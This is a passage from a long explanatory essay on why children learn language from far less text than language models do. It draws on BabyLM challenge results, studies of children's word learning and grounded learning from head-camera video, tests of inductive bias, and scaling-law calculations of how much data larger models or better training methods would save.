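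Later work suggests that the problem is letting people decide which examples are easy. Charpentier and colleagues describe two methods from 2025 that choose examples based on the model's own state. One prioritized the examples that most affected the model's predictions, and the other prioritized those it was least certain about. Both improved learning. The benefit came from grouping similar examples together, and it made little difference whether the easy ones came first. Repetition may be another reason for the failures. A model that goes through the whole corpus ten times has processed every difficult sentence by the end of the first pass, so any benefit of starting with easy ones could wear off over the remaining nine.

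Starting with simple text helped in one case, where entrants used a large model to write simplified versions of the training text. Networks with fewer than 200 million parameters did better when they saw the simple versions first, while larger ones did better with simple and original text mixed. A participant in the 2024 round, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), thought that ideas from children's language learning could improve training.

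The changes that helped most were technical:

- **Network design.** ELC-BERT lets each layer draw on the output of every earlier layer, with learned weights.
- **Training task.** GPT-BERT combines two kinds of prediction, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the tokens that the model finds hardest more often.
- **Recombined text.** Contextualizer joined passages from the corpus in new combinations 40 times over and reached 86% on BLiMP.
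- **Tokens that follow word structure.** One 2025 entry cut words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings. It reported scores about 20% higher on EWoK and 40% higher on entity tracking.

Few of these have anything to do with childhood, but they do show that the standard way of training language models uses text inefficiently when text is scarce. In the 2023 table, ELC-BERT scored higher on BLiMP with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million. Part of the data gap comes from design choices that developers made when they had plenty of text. This weakens the third premise of the argument from the data gap, which attributes the whole gap to how the learner works.

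### What 100 million words don't provide

Some parts of grammar are harder than others, even for the better models. In 2025, the organizers asked models for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "veed" and compared the answers with people's. The models made no progress on this during the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to improve.

World knowledge is much weaker. In 2025, every model scored below 60% on EWoK, where random guessing would score 50%. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models need billions of words to learn common sense. We would also expect it if children learn such things mostly by living among objects and people, since few film subtitles mention that a cup falls when you let go of it.

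Entity tracking scores are harder to interpret. In three of the four tracks, models mostly scored 40% or less, while a few in the smallest track did better. Scores in the Strict track started high, fell and then rose again during training. A model that has barely begun training can't be following which object is in which box, so the high early scores probably reflect an accidental preference among the five answers. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both this test and EWoK as supplementary because they appear noisier than the others.

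A study in the 2025 workshop also tested whether BabyLM models notice when a speaker breaks the usual rules of cooperative conversation, for instance by saying too little. Models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, but both did worse than children. This is one of the few direct comparisons with children in the project.

The most important missing ability is in-context learning. In 2023, the organizers first tried to run the GLUE tasks with instructions or examples in the prompt, but their baselines often did no better than chance, so they use fine-tuning instead. They reached the same conclusion when they looked into it again for 2025. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. In-context learning depends on these heads, which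 form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while ten passes through 100 million words amount to about 1.3 billion tokens.

Frank expected a model trained on a child's amount of language to produce incoherent autocomplete. Such models know more grammar than he expected, but he was right that they couldn't match a five-year-old learning a board game, since nobody has yet got a BabyLM model to learn reliably from instructions. The argument's second premise, that the child does at least as well as the model on the same amount of language, therefore holds for learning new tasks. On grammar, children and models are nearly tied, at least on tests like BLiMP.

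### How much like a child's experience it is

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that we can learn less about children from BabyLM results than the contest's aims suggest. They first object that a child hears a sentence once, whereas a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has processed a billion. The organizers had defended repeated passes on the grounds that people remember and replay what they hear. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a strong assumption about how children learn syntax, and that the organizers never justified it. The organizers now consider hundreds of repetitions implausible. A billion words is still only a 225th of what GPT-3 processed.

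Their second objection concerns the training text. Entrants may replace the official corpus with their own, and the winners have moved away from childlike input. GPT-BERT's 2024 version took a third of its text from the BabyLM corpus, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing by a language model. Only about 10% was speech to children. The 2025 winner in the smaller track used none. The text counted as child-directed speech also includes a good deal of speech by the children themselves. Bazin and colleagues find that developmentally realistic text has mixed effects on test scores, and Edman and Fraser mention that some of it lowers them. Children learn from this kind of speech, so a model that does better without it is probably learning differently.

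The BabyLM rules forbid a small model from copying a larger one's internal states or probabilities, but since 2025 they have allowed some use of a larger model's writing and feedback. The word limit includes this text but not the trillions of words that the larger model learned from. A summary by such a model may be much more informative than 100 million words of ordinary talk, so we can't infer from Qwenfant's 11-point gain what a learner could get from a child's input alone.

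Critics also question what the grammar tests measure. BLiMP only requires a model to choose between two sentences, while people can tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version. Some critics argue that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on the sentence's meaning. The organizers answer that linguists have long used sentence pairs to study people's grammar, and that near-human scores reflect real grammatical generalizations. Bazin and colleagues add that purely masked models, which include ELC-BERT, can't produce sentences the way a speaker does, and learning to talk is a large part of what a child achieves.

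*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on an entry in the fourth round, treats the BabyLM contest as a common way to study learning from limited text, which doesn't require fully simulating how a child learns. The organizers separated these two aims when they assessed the first round, concluding that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset but don't yet do so by cognitively plausible means.

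The first half of that verdict survives most of the objections. Children don't go through the same text 450 times, but the repetition added no new sentences, so whatever ELC-BERT learned about English grammar came from those 100 million words and the design of the network. The 2023 rules also required Strict entrants to use only the official corpus, which ruled out help from larger models. Its results are evidence against the strong form of the claim that a child's input contains too little information to learn grammar from. They aren't conclusive, because nearly half of the corpus was written text, which young children don't read. BabyBERTa is better evidence, because it scored 80.3% on its grammar test after training on 5 million words of the kind of language that children encounter.

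## Whether models given children's input learn as children do

A model can match a child's score on a grammar test and still have learned differently. To check, researchers train models on roughly the language that children get, then measure how quickly a model learns each new word and which rule it adopts when several would fit what it has seen.

### How quickly children and models learn words

In his 2026 paper on word learning, Frank starts by comparing each word to a bucket that gains a drop every time a child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child has learned the word. If all drops are the same size, a child who has heard twice as much language has twice as much in every bucket. Frank wanted to know whether the drops grow as children get older, meaning that older children learn more each time they hear a word.

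Frank's data are checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. He used five collections covering 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. Three were from children learning American English, one from Norwegian children and one from Japanese children. The parents had filled in the checklist at least three times for each child, so Frank could follow individual children as they grew.

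In his model, the probability that child $i$ says word $j$ depends on the child's ability, $\theta_i$, and the word's difficulty, $\delta_j$:

$$P(\text{child } i \text{ says word } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}.$$

Ability grows with age, $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. Together, the two formulas make the odds of saying a word proportional to $t^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ (kappa) is 1, the odds rise in proportion to the amount of language the child has heard, because children hear language at a fairly steady rate. Frank checked this rate in four sets of recordings and found no clear change with age. If $\kappa$ is above 1, language heard later adds more to the odds than the same amount heard earlier, which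 Frank calls an accelerating accumulator.

His estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. To see how much that matters, take a word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 18 months:

| Age | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 10.6 | Chance if κ = 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 21 months | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| 24 months | 13% | 70% | 84% |
| 30 months | 16% | 96% | 99% |

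A model with constant drops can't describe real children. When Frank fixed $\kappa$ at 1, the best fit had children learning some of the checklist words at five months and others at 21 years. The accelerating version had them learning all the words between 14 and 35 months. By his estimate, 99.5% of children have a $\kappa$ above 1.

Children learn more from an hour of talk as they get older, so a child gains more from it at two and a half than at one and a half. Frank gives the example of a toddler, who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler, who may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

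He then trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For each of several hundred checklist words, he measured how fast the model's predictions improved as it got more data, in the same units as $\kappa$. The values clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. Repeated passes over the same text might have hidden an acceleration, so he also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words, and again found none. When he applied the models' method to the children's data, the typical values in two of the English datasets were still about 8 and 10, so the result did not depend on measuring children and models differently.

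The models got constant proportional returns instead. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict speech perfectly. In Frank's models, each doubling of the training text removed about 20% of the avoidable loss on the checklist words, whether the text grew from 1 million words to 2 million or from 12 million to 24 million. At that rate, each halving of the avoidable loss requires almost nine times as much text. A learner that improves this way soon needs enormous amounts of text, so Frank's suggestion that acceleration helps explain the data gap is plausible.

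He explains why children speed up in two ways. Their memory improves and they recognize words faster, so they get more out of each sentence. They also learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out what a new word means.

The first explanation also points to the comparison's main weakness, which is that $\kappa$ measures brain maturation and control of the mouth together with experience. A 20-month-old who understands a word but can't pronounce it counts as not having learned it, so some of the acceleration may have little to do with learning from language. Children who start a second language at five would be a useful comparison, because they are older but new to the words. Frank acknowledges that parents' reports mix vocabulary with general talkativeness, and that his evidence comes from statistical fit rather than an experiment that changed how children learn.

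The models were also small and conventional. GPT-3 could use "farduddle" after reading one definition, so a large model can learn a word quickly from its prompt. But Frank's result concerns what a standard model learns by training on a child's amount of text, and the roughly tenfold difference in $\kappa$ is much too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

### Models trained on one child's experience

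Frank's models learned from text pooled from many families. A child learns from one household, and can see what people are talking about. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, about 225,000 words in all. The footage covers only about 1% of his waking hours during those months.

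The model has two networks, one that turns a video frame into a list of numbers and one that does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. The researchers didn't build in any assumptions about which things words are likely to refer to. To test the model, they gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%.

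| Model | 22 things in the boy's own videos | 64 kinds of object on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the boy's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with utterances matched to the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The results in the first column are impressive because the model came within about five points of CLIP with a tiny fraction of its data. When the researchers mismatched the words and pictures, the model learned almost nothing, so it must have relied on words being spoken while their objects were in view. Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can make a real start on learning word meanings without strong built-in biases. They leave open whether children also use such biases, or clues like where a speaker is looking.

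The model recognized a ball in the boy's surroundings much more reliably than it recognized everyday objects in catalogue-style photographs. Some of its mistakes also came from having so little evidence. The boy's family talked about hands mainly while he was playing with sand, so the model, which lacked the other evidence a child has about hands, associated "hand" with sand.

Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalizations. That seems right for a toddler's first nouns, but the study doesn't test anything that a model would normally need billions of words to learn.

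Two years later, Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with all three children in the same collection of recordings, using software to transcribe more than 500 hours of video. They tested each child's models on 41 kinds of object, using videos from that child that were not used in training. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a girl whose parents often talked about things that weren't in view. On photographs with white backgrounds, the models for two of the three children, including the girl's, did little better than guessing, at 28% to 30%.

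About 3.5 times as much data from the first boy raised accuracy on the original test surprisingly little, from 56.9% to 63.2%. The test may partly explain the small gain, since even CLIP scores only 66.7% on it, but these results show no sign of learning speeding up with more data, as it does in children.

Other researchers have made the method more childlike. Vong and colleagues' model went through the recordings many times in shuffled order, while a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trained a model on the video as a single chronological stream, and the model still learned to connect words with what they refer to. *Objects Before Words* (2026) had the model pick out and follow possible objects before matching them to speech, which raised accuracy by 2.6 points on a 15-category version of the test. Infants also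 have a notion of objects very early, so it is reasonable to give a model this bias toward objects, but it explains only a little of what the model was missing.

Individual children's transcripts are also useful without the pictures. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained separate models on transcripts of speech from each of 20 English-speaking homes. Even the longest transcript had only 725,600 tokens, fewer than a child hears in a month at Frank's upper rate. On Zorro, the grammar test used for BabyBERTa, guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 averaged 55% when trained on one family and scored 67% when trained on all 20 together. It did no better than guessing on world knowledge in either case.

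The same study found that how well the models predicted a word was correlated with the age at which children began to say it. This doesn't necessarily mean that models and children learn alike, because a word that parents use constantly in short, clear sentences is likely to be easy for almost any learner.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, show that such a resemblance can mislead. They trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and tested every model on speech from all of them. Models did better on speech from the home they were trained on by 0.77 bits per word, giving each word about 1.7 times the probability on average. The advantage was smaller but still present six to twelve months later.

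This advantage looks rather like a child getting used to its own family, but about 95% of it came from the 6% of test words that were missing from a model's training data, such as the names of people and household objects. Feng and Frank also tried a simple program that only counts sequences of up to five words. Its results on which homes resembled each other largely matched those of the neural networks (a correlation of 0.91), though nobody thinks children learn language by counting such sequences. Feng and Frank say they use their models to study the training data, not to reproduce how children learn.

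### Which rule a learner chooses

Linzen's argument was about inductive bias, so the most relevant experiments are those in which the training data fit more than one rule. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) created the MSGS test, which BabyLM later adopted. They designed it to test separately whether a model can detect a grammatical feature and whether it relies on that feature when something simpler would also work.

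One of their features is whether the main verb of a sentence ends in "-ing":

- Cats who eat mice are purring.
- Cats who are eating mice purr.

Only the first sentence has the feature, because "eating" in the second is not the main verb. The researchers first fine-tuned models to sort sentences by this feature alone. They used the original RoBERTa and 12 versions trained on less data, between 1 million and 1 billion words. Most could do it, although those trained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the four grammatical features in the test.

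The researchers then made the examples ambiguous by pairing each grammatical feature with superficial ones, such as whether the sentence contains "the", so that a rule based on either would fit. The 12 models trained on less data mostly learned the superficial rule. Only the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, tended to learn the grammatical rule overall. It usually ignored "the" but often relied on other superficial features, such as capitalization.

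The researchers also replaced a few of the 10,000 or so ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule, to see how many it took to change a model's mind:

| Words of training text | Clarifying examples needed per 10,000 before grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 for a full switch |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Few or none |

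So the models could detect these features long before they preferred to use them, and most of the extra text went toward learning which features matter. This fits Linzen's point that a learner with weak biases needs more data to rule out the wrong rules. However, the amounts apply to RoBERTa, not neural networks in general. ELC-BERT, the BabyLM winner, leaned toward grammatical rules after only 10 million words, though with thousands of passes over them. Sorting sentences into two groups is also quite unlike anything a toddler does.

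English questions allow a closer comparison with children. Consider the sentence "The boy who has talked can read." English speakers make it a question by moving "can", which belongs to the main clause:

- Can the boy who has talked read?
- Has the boy who talked can read?

Moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, whichever clause it belongs to, produces the second question. That rule is simpler, and it works for almost every question a child hears. For example, "Those are your checkers" becomes "Are those your checkers?" under both rules. Yet children between three and five strongly favor the main-clause rule, and they rarely move the wrong auxiliary, though they make plenty of other mistakes.

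Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, tested whether models would do the same. They trained two kinds of network, transformers (the design behind GPT-3) and the older LSTMs, on 8.5 million words of speech to American children. Neither is built to look for clauses inside clauses. The researchers gave the models six versions of a question and checked which one got the highest probability. Over 70% of the time, it was a version formed by a rule that depended at least partly on word order. The correct version was the second-rarest choice. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the top choice was typically "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?"

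In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real conversations. The models almost always chose the right first word for ordinary questions, but on sentences like the one about the boy, they mostly followed the first-auxiliary rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries, such as "can" and "do", the choice could depend on which words were involved, as if the model had no general rule. First training the models to predict the next word, using all 8.5 million words, made the LSTMs slightly better and the transformers slightly worse.

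The same models did well on many parts of Zorro, so a good average score on a grammar test can hide a mistake that children hardly ever make. I expect most three-year-olds would do worse than these models on some of the other items, but nobody has given the test to children that age.

The result doesn't prove that children are born expecting clauses inside clauses. The models were trained on 8.5 million words, slightly below the range of 10 to 33 million that American children hear by age three. The models also had no information about intonation, the scene or what the speaker wanted, and any of these might help a child find the right rule. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that people need either stronger biases than these networks have or information beyond the words. They add that failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a model could pass by a shortcut that the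 test doesn't catch.

Models trained on large amounts of internet text have done well on similar questions. It seems enough text can make up for whatever children have that models lack, although those experiments also used different networks and tests.

### The dispute over what models can tell linguists

The language scientists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" that linguists should study models, even if models learn so differently from children. They hold that models don't replace theories of grammar, but do show how a system can learn and represent grammar. The article drew many critical commentaries, which Futrell and Mahowald quote and answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

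Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models learn probabilities over strings of words from vast amounts of data, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Murphy and colleagues write that models capture statistical regularities but don't infer grammar the way people do. Howitt and Lidz, and McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, argue that models and children follow fundamentally different paths as they learn.

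The linguist Philip Resnik objects that if aliens learned to produce human language by reading everything ever written, we would have no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. A model that talks like a person may also use different mechanisms to do so.

Futrell and Mahowald's answer to Bolhuis and colleagues is convincing. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as people learn language from sound but represent more than sounds. Researchers have found hierarchical structure inside models by changing their internal activity and watching how the output changes. Futrell and Mahowald also cite an experiment in which networks that had learned the wrong rule for questions learned the right one from the same data when the training objective was changed.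 But that data was artificial, and the new objective resembles next-word prediction, which didn't help Yedetore and colleagues' models when they were trained on real speech to children.

They concede more on development, accepting that models may follow a different path, but reply that any system that learns a language shows something about how such learning is possible. In their view, the success of models counts against the idea that a learner needs strict, built-in rules specific to language. Softer preferences may be enough, and some could also be useful for other kinds of learning. They add that such preferences could still be innate in people.

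One reply to Resnik is to imagine dolphins who are scientists and suddenly get some sharks to study. The dolphins would learn a lot about what catching prey requires, even though sharks do it differently.

Some critics also object that a model able to learn "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any human language, can't tell us much about people. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible version of English in one well-known study was harder for models to learn than real English. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian.

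Futrell and Mahowald's last complaint is that critics treat the limits of today's research as permanent. As an example, they cite Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 criticism of a neural network that learned the English past tense. Much of that criticism concerned the network's odd way of encoding sounds. It was correct, but later networks dropped that encoding. Futrell and Mahowald want more models trained on human-sized amounts of data, since such models cost very little to run. They say it would be informative if some structures could not be learned from that much data.

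Lupyan supports them in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025). He calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they fit one theory of grammar. Children use language skilfully before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so he doesn't think a model has to pass that kind of test either.

Both sides have a point, partly because they have different models in mind. The models that have clearly learned to use language were trained on billions or trillions of words, so they show that a general-purpose learner can acquire grammar from text, but not that it can do so from the amount a child receives. Models trained on that smaller amount form questions wrongly and show no acceleration.

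### Different learning and different knowledge

"Not humanlike" can mean that a model learns differently or that it ends up knowing something different, and one doesn't imply the other. A five-year-old and a model trained on much of the internet may both produce "Can the boy who has talked read?" but have learned to form such questions in quite different ways. Frank's $\kappa$ is evidence about how his models learn, and would still be even if they eventually knew every word on the checklist.

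Yedetore and colleagues' models learned a different rule from the one children use. This shows a difference in knowledge, but only at one amount of data. If more text corrects the rule, as results from internet-trained models suggest, the lasting difference between models and children is how much data they need, which was the original observation about GPT-3.

Some differences in knowledge may be harder to notice. RoBERTa could detect grammatical features but still often sorted sentences by superficial ones, such as capital letters. An ordinary grammar test would miss this preference, because it shows up only when two rules fit the examples equally well. Futrell and Mahowald also accept that models sometimes analyze sentences wrongly and don't always generalize as people do. A critic who wants to show that language models have a different kind of knowledge, not just a slower way of getting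 it, would need to find mistakes like these that persist however much text the models get.

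## Whether larger models or better training would close the gap

GPT-3 may have learned inefficiently partly because it was too small. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models reach a given loss with less data. The brain has hundreds of times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters, so a brain-sized network might need about as little language as a person does. Better training methods also reduce the data needed, and researchers have measured the reduction for several of them.

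### The brain-size argument

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted formulas to the results, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. According to these formulas, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

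In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers the hope that larger models will close the gap, then argues against it. He thinks the largest current models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, matching the brain would take a model 20 times larger than these and about 570 times larger than GPT-3.

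There is little reason to think a synapse is equivalent to a parameter. A parameter is a single number, while a synapse is part of a living cell that processes signals in its branches before passing them on. Researchers who imitated a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron needed an artificial network with five to eight layers, which suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain's computing power. But much of what a cell does may be irrelevant to the computation, and most of the brain isn't devoted to language. One synapse could easily be equivalent to ten parameters, or to a tenth of one.

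### What unlimited parameters would save

A scaling law lets us avoid this problem by asking how much data a model with unlimited parameters would save. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this formula to the results:

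$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

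The two penalties are separate, so adding parameters can remove only the first. To see how much data that saves, start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training computation. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a fixed total, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter penalty is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and together they come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. A model with unlimited parameters has only a data penalty. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, $D'$, where

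$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With the published exponents, this is $1.82^{3.57}$, or about 8.5. Even infinitely many parameters would save less than nine-tenths of the data.

The published constants have a known fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in one of DeepMind's graphs and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind's constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods and the corrected constants give about 20. Separately, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to results from a different collection of web text and assumed that the two exponents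 were equal.

GPT-3 needs its own calculation because it was far from compute-optimal, with only 1.7 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's constants, its parameter penalty was just 0.06 and its data penalty was 0.25. Removing the smaller penalty doesn't save much:

| Source of the constants | α | β | Saving for a compute-optimal model | Saving for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 2.2 times |
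| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7.1 times | 2.7 times |

Kaplan and colleagues' older formula combines parameters and data differently but gives a similar data saving for GPT-3, a factor of 1.8. So even with unlimited parameters, GPT-3 would have needed more than 100 billion tokens. That is at least 800 times a child's 100 million words, compared with 2,250 times for the real GPT-3.

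### Are people on a different curve?

Patel does the compute-optimal version of this calculation and gets about a tenfold saving in data. He thinks people learn thousands to millions of times more efficiently than models, so he concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

The formula compares learners at the same loss, while the thousandfold gap compares amounts of text. Nobody knows what loss to assign to a child, and adults predict web text worse than GPT-3 does. Placing a person on the graph therefore requires choosing some other ability to compare. The choice matters because the best BabyLM models, trained on 100 million words, come close to people on grammar tests but can't reliably learn a task from instructions. Patel's conclusion is much better supported for learning from instructions than for grammar.

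The formula may also be inaccurate this far outside the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest training set was nearly 40 times what a child hears while growing up, and their largest models had about 16 billion parameters, a six-thousandth of the brain's synapse count. All the models were transformers that processed their text only once. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse as training compute rises further above that of the models used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effect of adding parameters depends on the amount of data, and this formula mostly extrapolates better.

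The formula is least accurate for models that are very large for their data. A brain would be such a model, since a child has about one token for every 750,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five oversized models out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar computing power. These five did worse than the formula predicts, so they give no reason to expect a brain-sized model to do better.

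Results from smaller amounts of text support Patel. Frank's small GPT-2 models reduced their avoidable loss by 20% with each doubling of the text. This corresponds to a data exponent of about 0.32, which is between the original and corrected values of $\beta$. So language models seem to improve at about the same rate whether they have a few million words or hundreds of billions. Frank also found that children's learning accelerates, which is more direct evidence than a ratio of word counts that children follow a different curve from the models.

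*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the brain-size argument. Its models were trained on only 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which a child in a talkative home might hear by age thirteen. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training text that didn't help it predict new text.

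Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's weights toward zero. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the largest model came within about 0.04 of the estimated limit of 3.43. Standard training would need 2.09 times as much data to match that model, and an estimated 2.29 times as much to match one with unlimited parameters. The estimates for unlimited parameters are extrapolated from four model sizes, the largest of which has about 70,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a much larger network of the same kind would begin to learn like a child.

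People are on a different curve, but AI may still be able to reach it. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training methods should aim to raise both exponents. With the data exponent, $\beta$, at 0.28, halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much text. If $\beta$ were 0.5, it would take four times as much.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to save text is to use it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model learns almost as much from repeated text as from new text for about four passes, after which each pass adds less. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains the formula they used. If each pass is worth a fraction $\delta$ less than the one before, $k$ passes over $U$ tokens are worth

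$$U\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^{k}}{\delta}$$

tokens of new text. If $\delta$ were 10%, for example, even endless repetition would be worth no more than ten times the original text. Kim and colleagues found that the reality can be worse, because after too many passes the model overfits and its loss goes back up.

Kim and colleagues got further by combining strong weight decay with ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the text in a different order, so they learn somewhat different patterns. Matching an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each would otherwise take 3.75 times as much data. They estimate that this figure would approach 5.17 as both the ensembles and the models in them grew.

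In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a larger saving. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on repeated passes through 100 million tokens. Every two passes, they saved a copy of the model and then raised the learning rate so that training moved on to a different solution. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies' predictions, using text the models had not trained on to set the weight of each. The system matched the loss that nanochat, an open-source program for training small models, would reach with 12.9 times as much text. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physical tasks, the saving was 16-fold.

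The table shows what each saving is relative to, since the starting points differ:

| Method | Training text | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | Tuned standard training |
| The same, unlimited parameters (estimate) | 200 million tokens | 2.29 times | Tuned standard training |
| Ensemble of five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | Tuned standard training |
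| Unlimited ensemble and parameters (estimate) | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times | Tuned standard training |
| Ordinary ensemble of eight models | 100 million tokens | About 10 times | nanochat |
| q0 | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times | nanochat |
| Ensemble of eight, further training on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times | Default settings |

Most of q0's data saving comes from methods that already existed, since an ordinary ensemble saved about 10 times by the same measure. For the mathematics result, Kim and colleagues further trained a pretrained model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Their ensemble averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. But some of the gain came from changing the batch size, which might have helped the single model too.

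These savings require a lot of computation. In its largest version, q0 made 960 passes over its text in total, or 96 billion tokens, nearly a third of what GPT-3 processed. The result matched what nanochat would learn from about 1.3 billion tokens. Answering a question also means running many of the saved copies, although a few dozen work almost as well as all of them.

Other methods create additional text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model learns to write one document from another on a related subject. It then writes new documents based on the existing corpus, and developers mix them into the training text. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If accuracy improves in step with the loss, that gain is equivalent to having four or five times as much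 real text, rather than twelve times, because the first extra text helps most.

The extra training data doesn't have to be language. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens describing grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and this preparation worked better than ten times as many tokens of web text. The grids contained no English, so the benefit must have come from something more general, such as practice at working out a rule from examples. In a small way, this gave the model a useful inductive bias before it trained on language, as Linzen thought people's brains give them.

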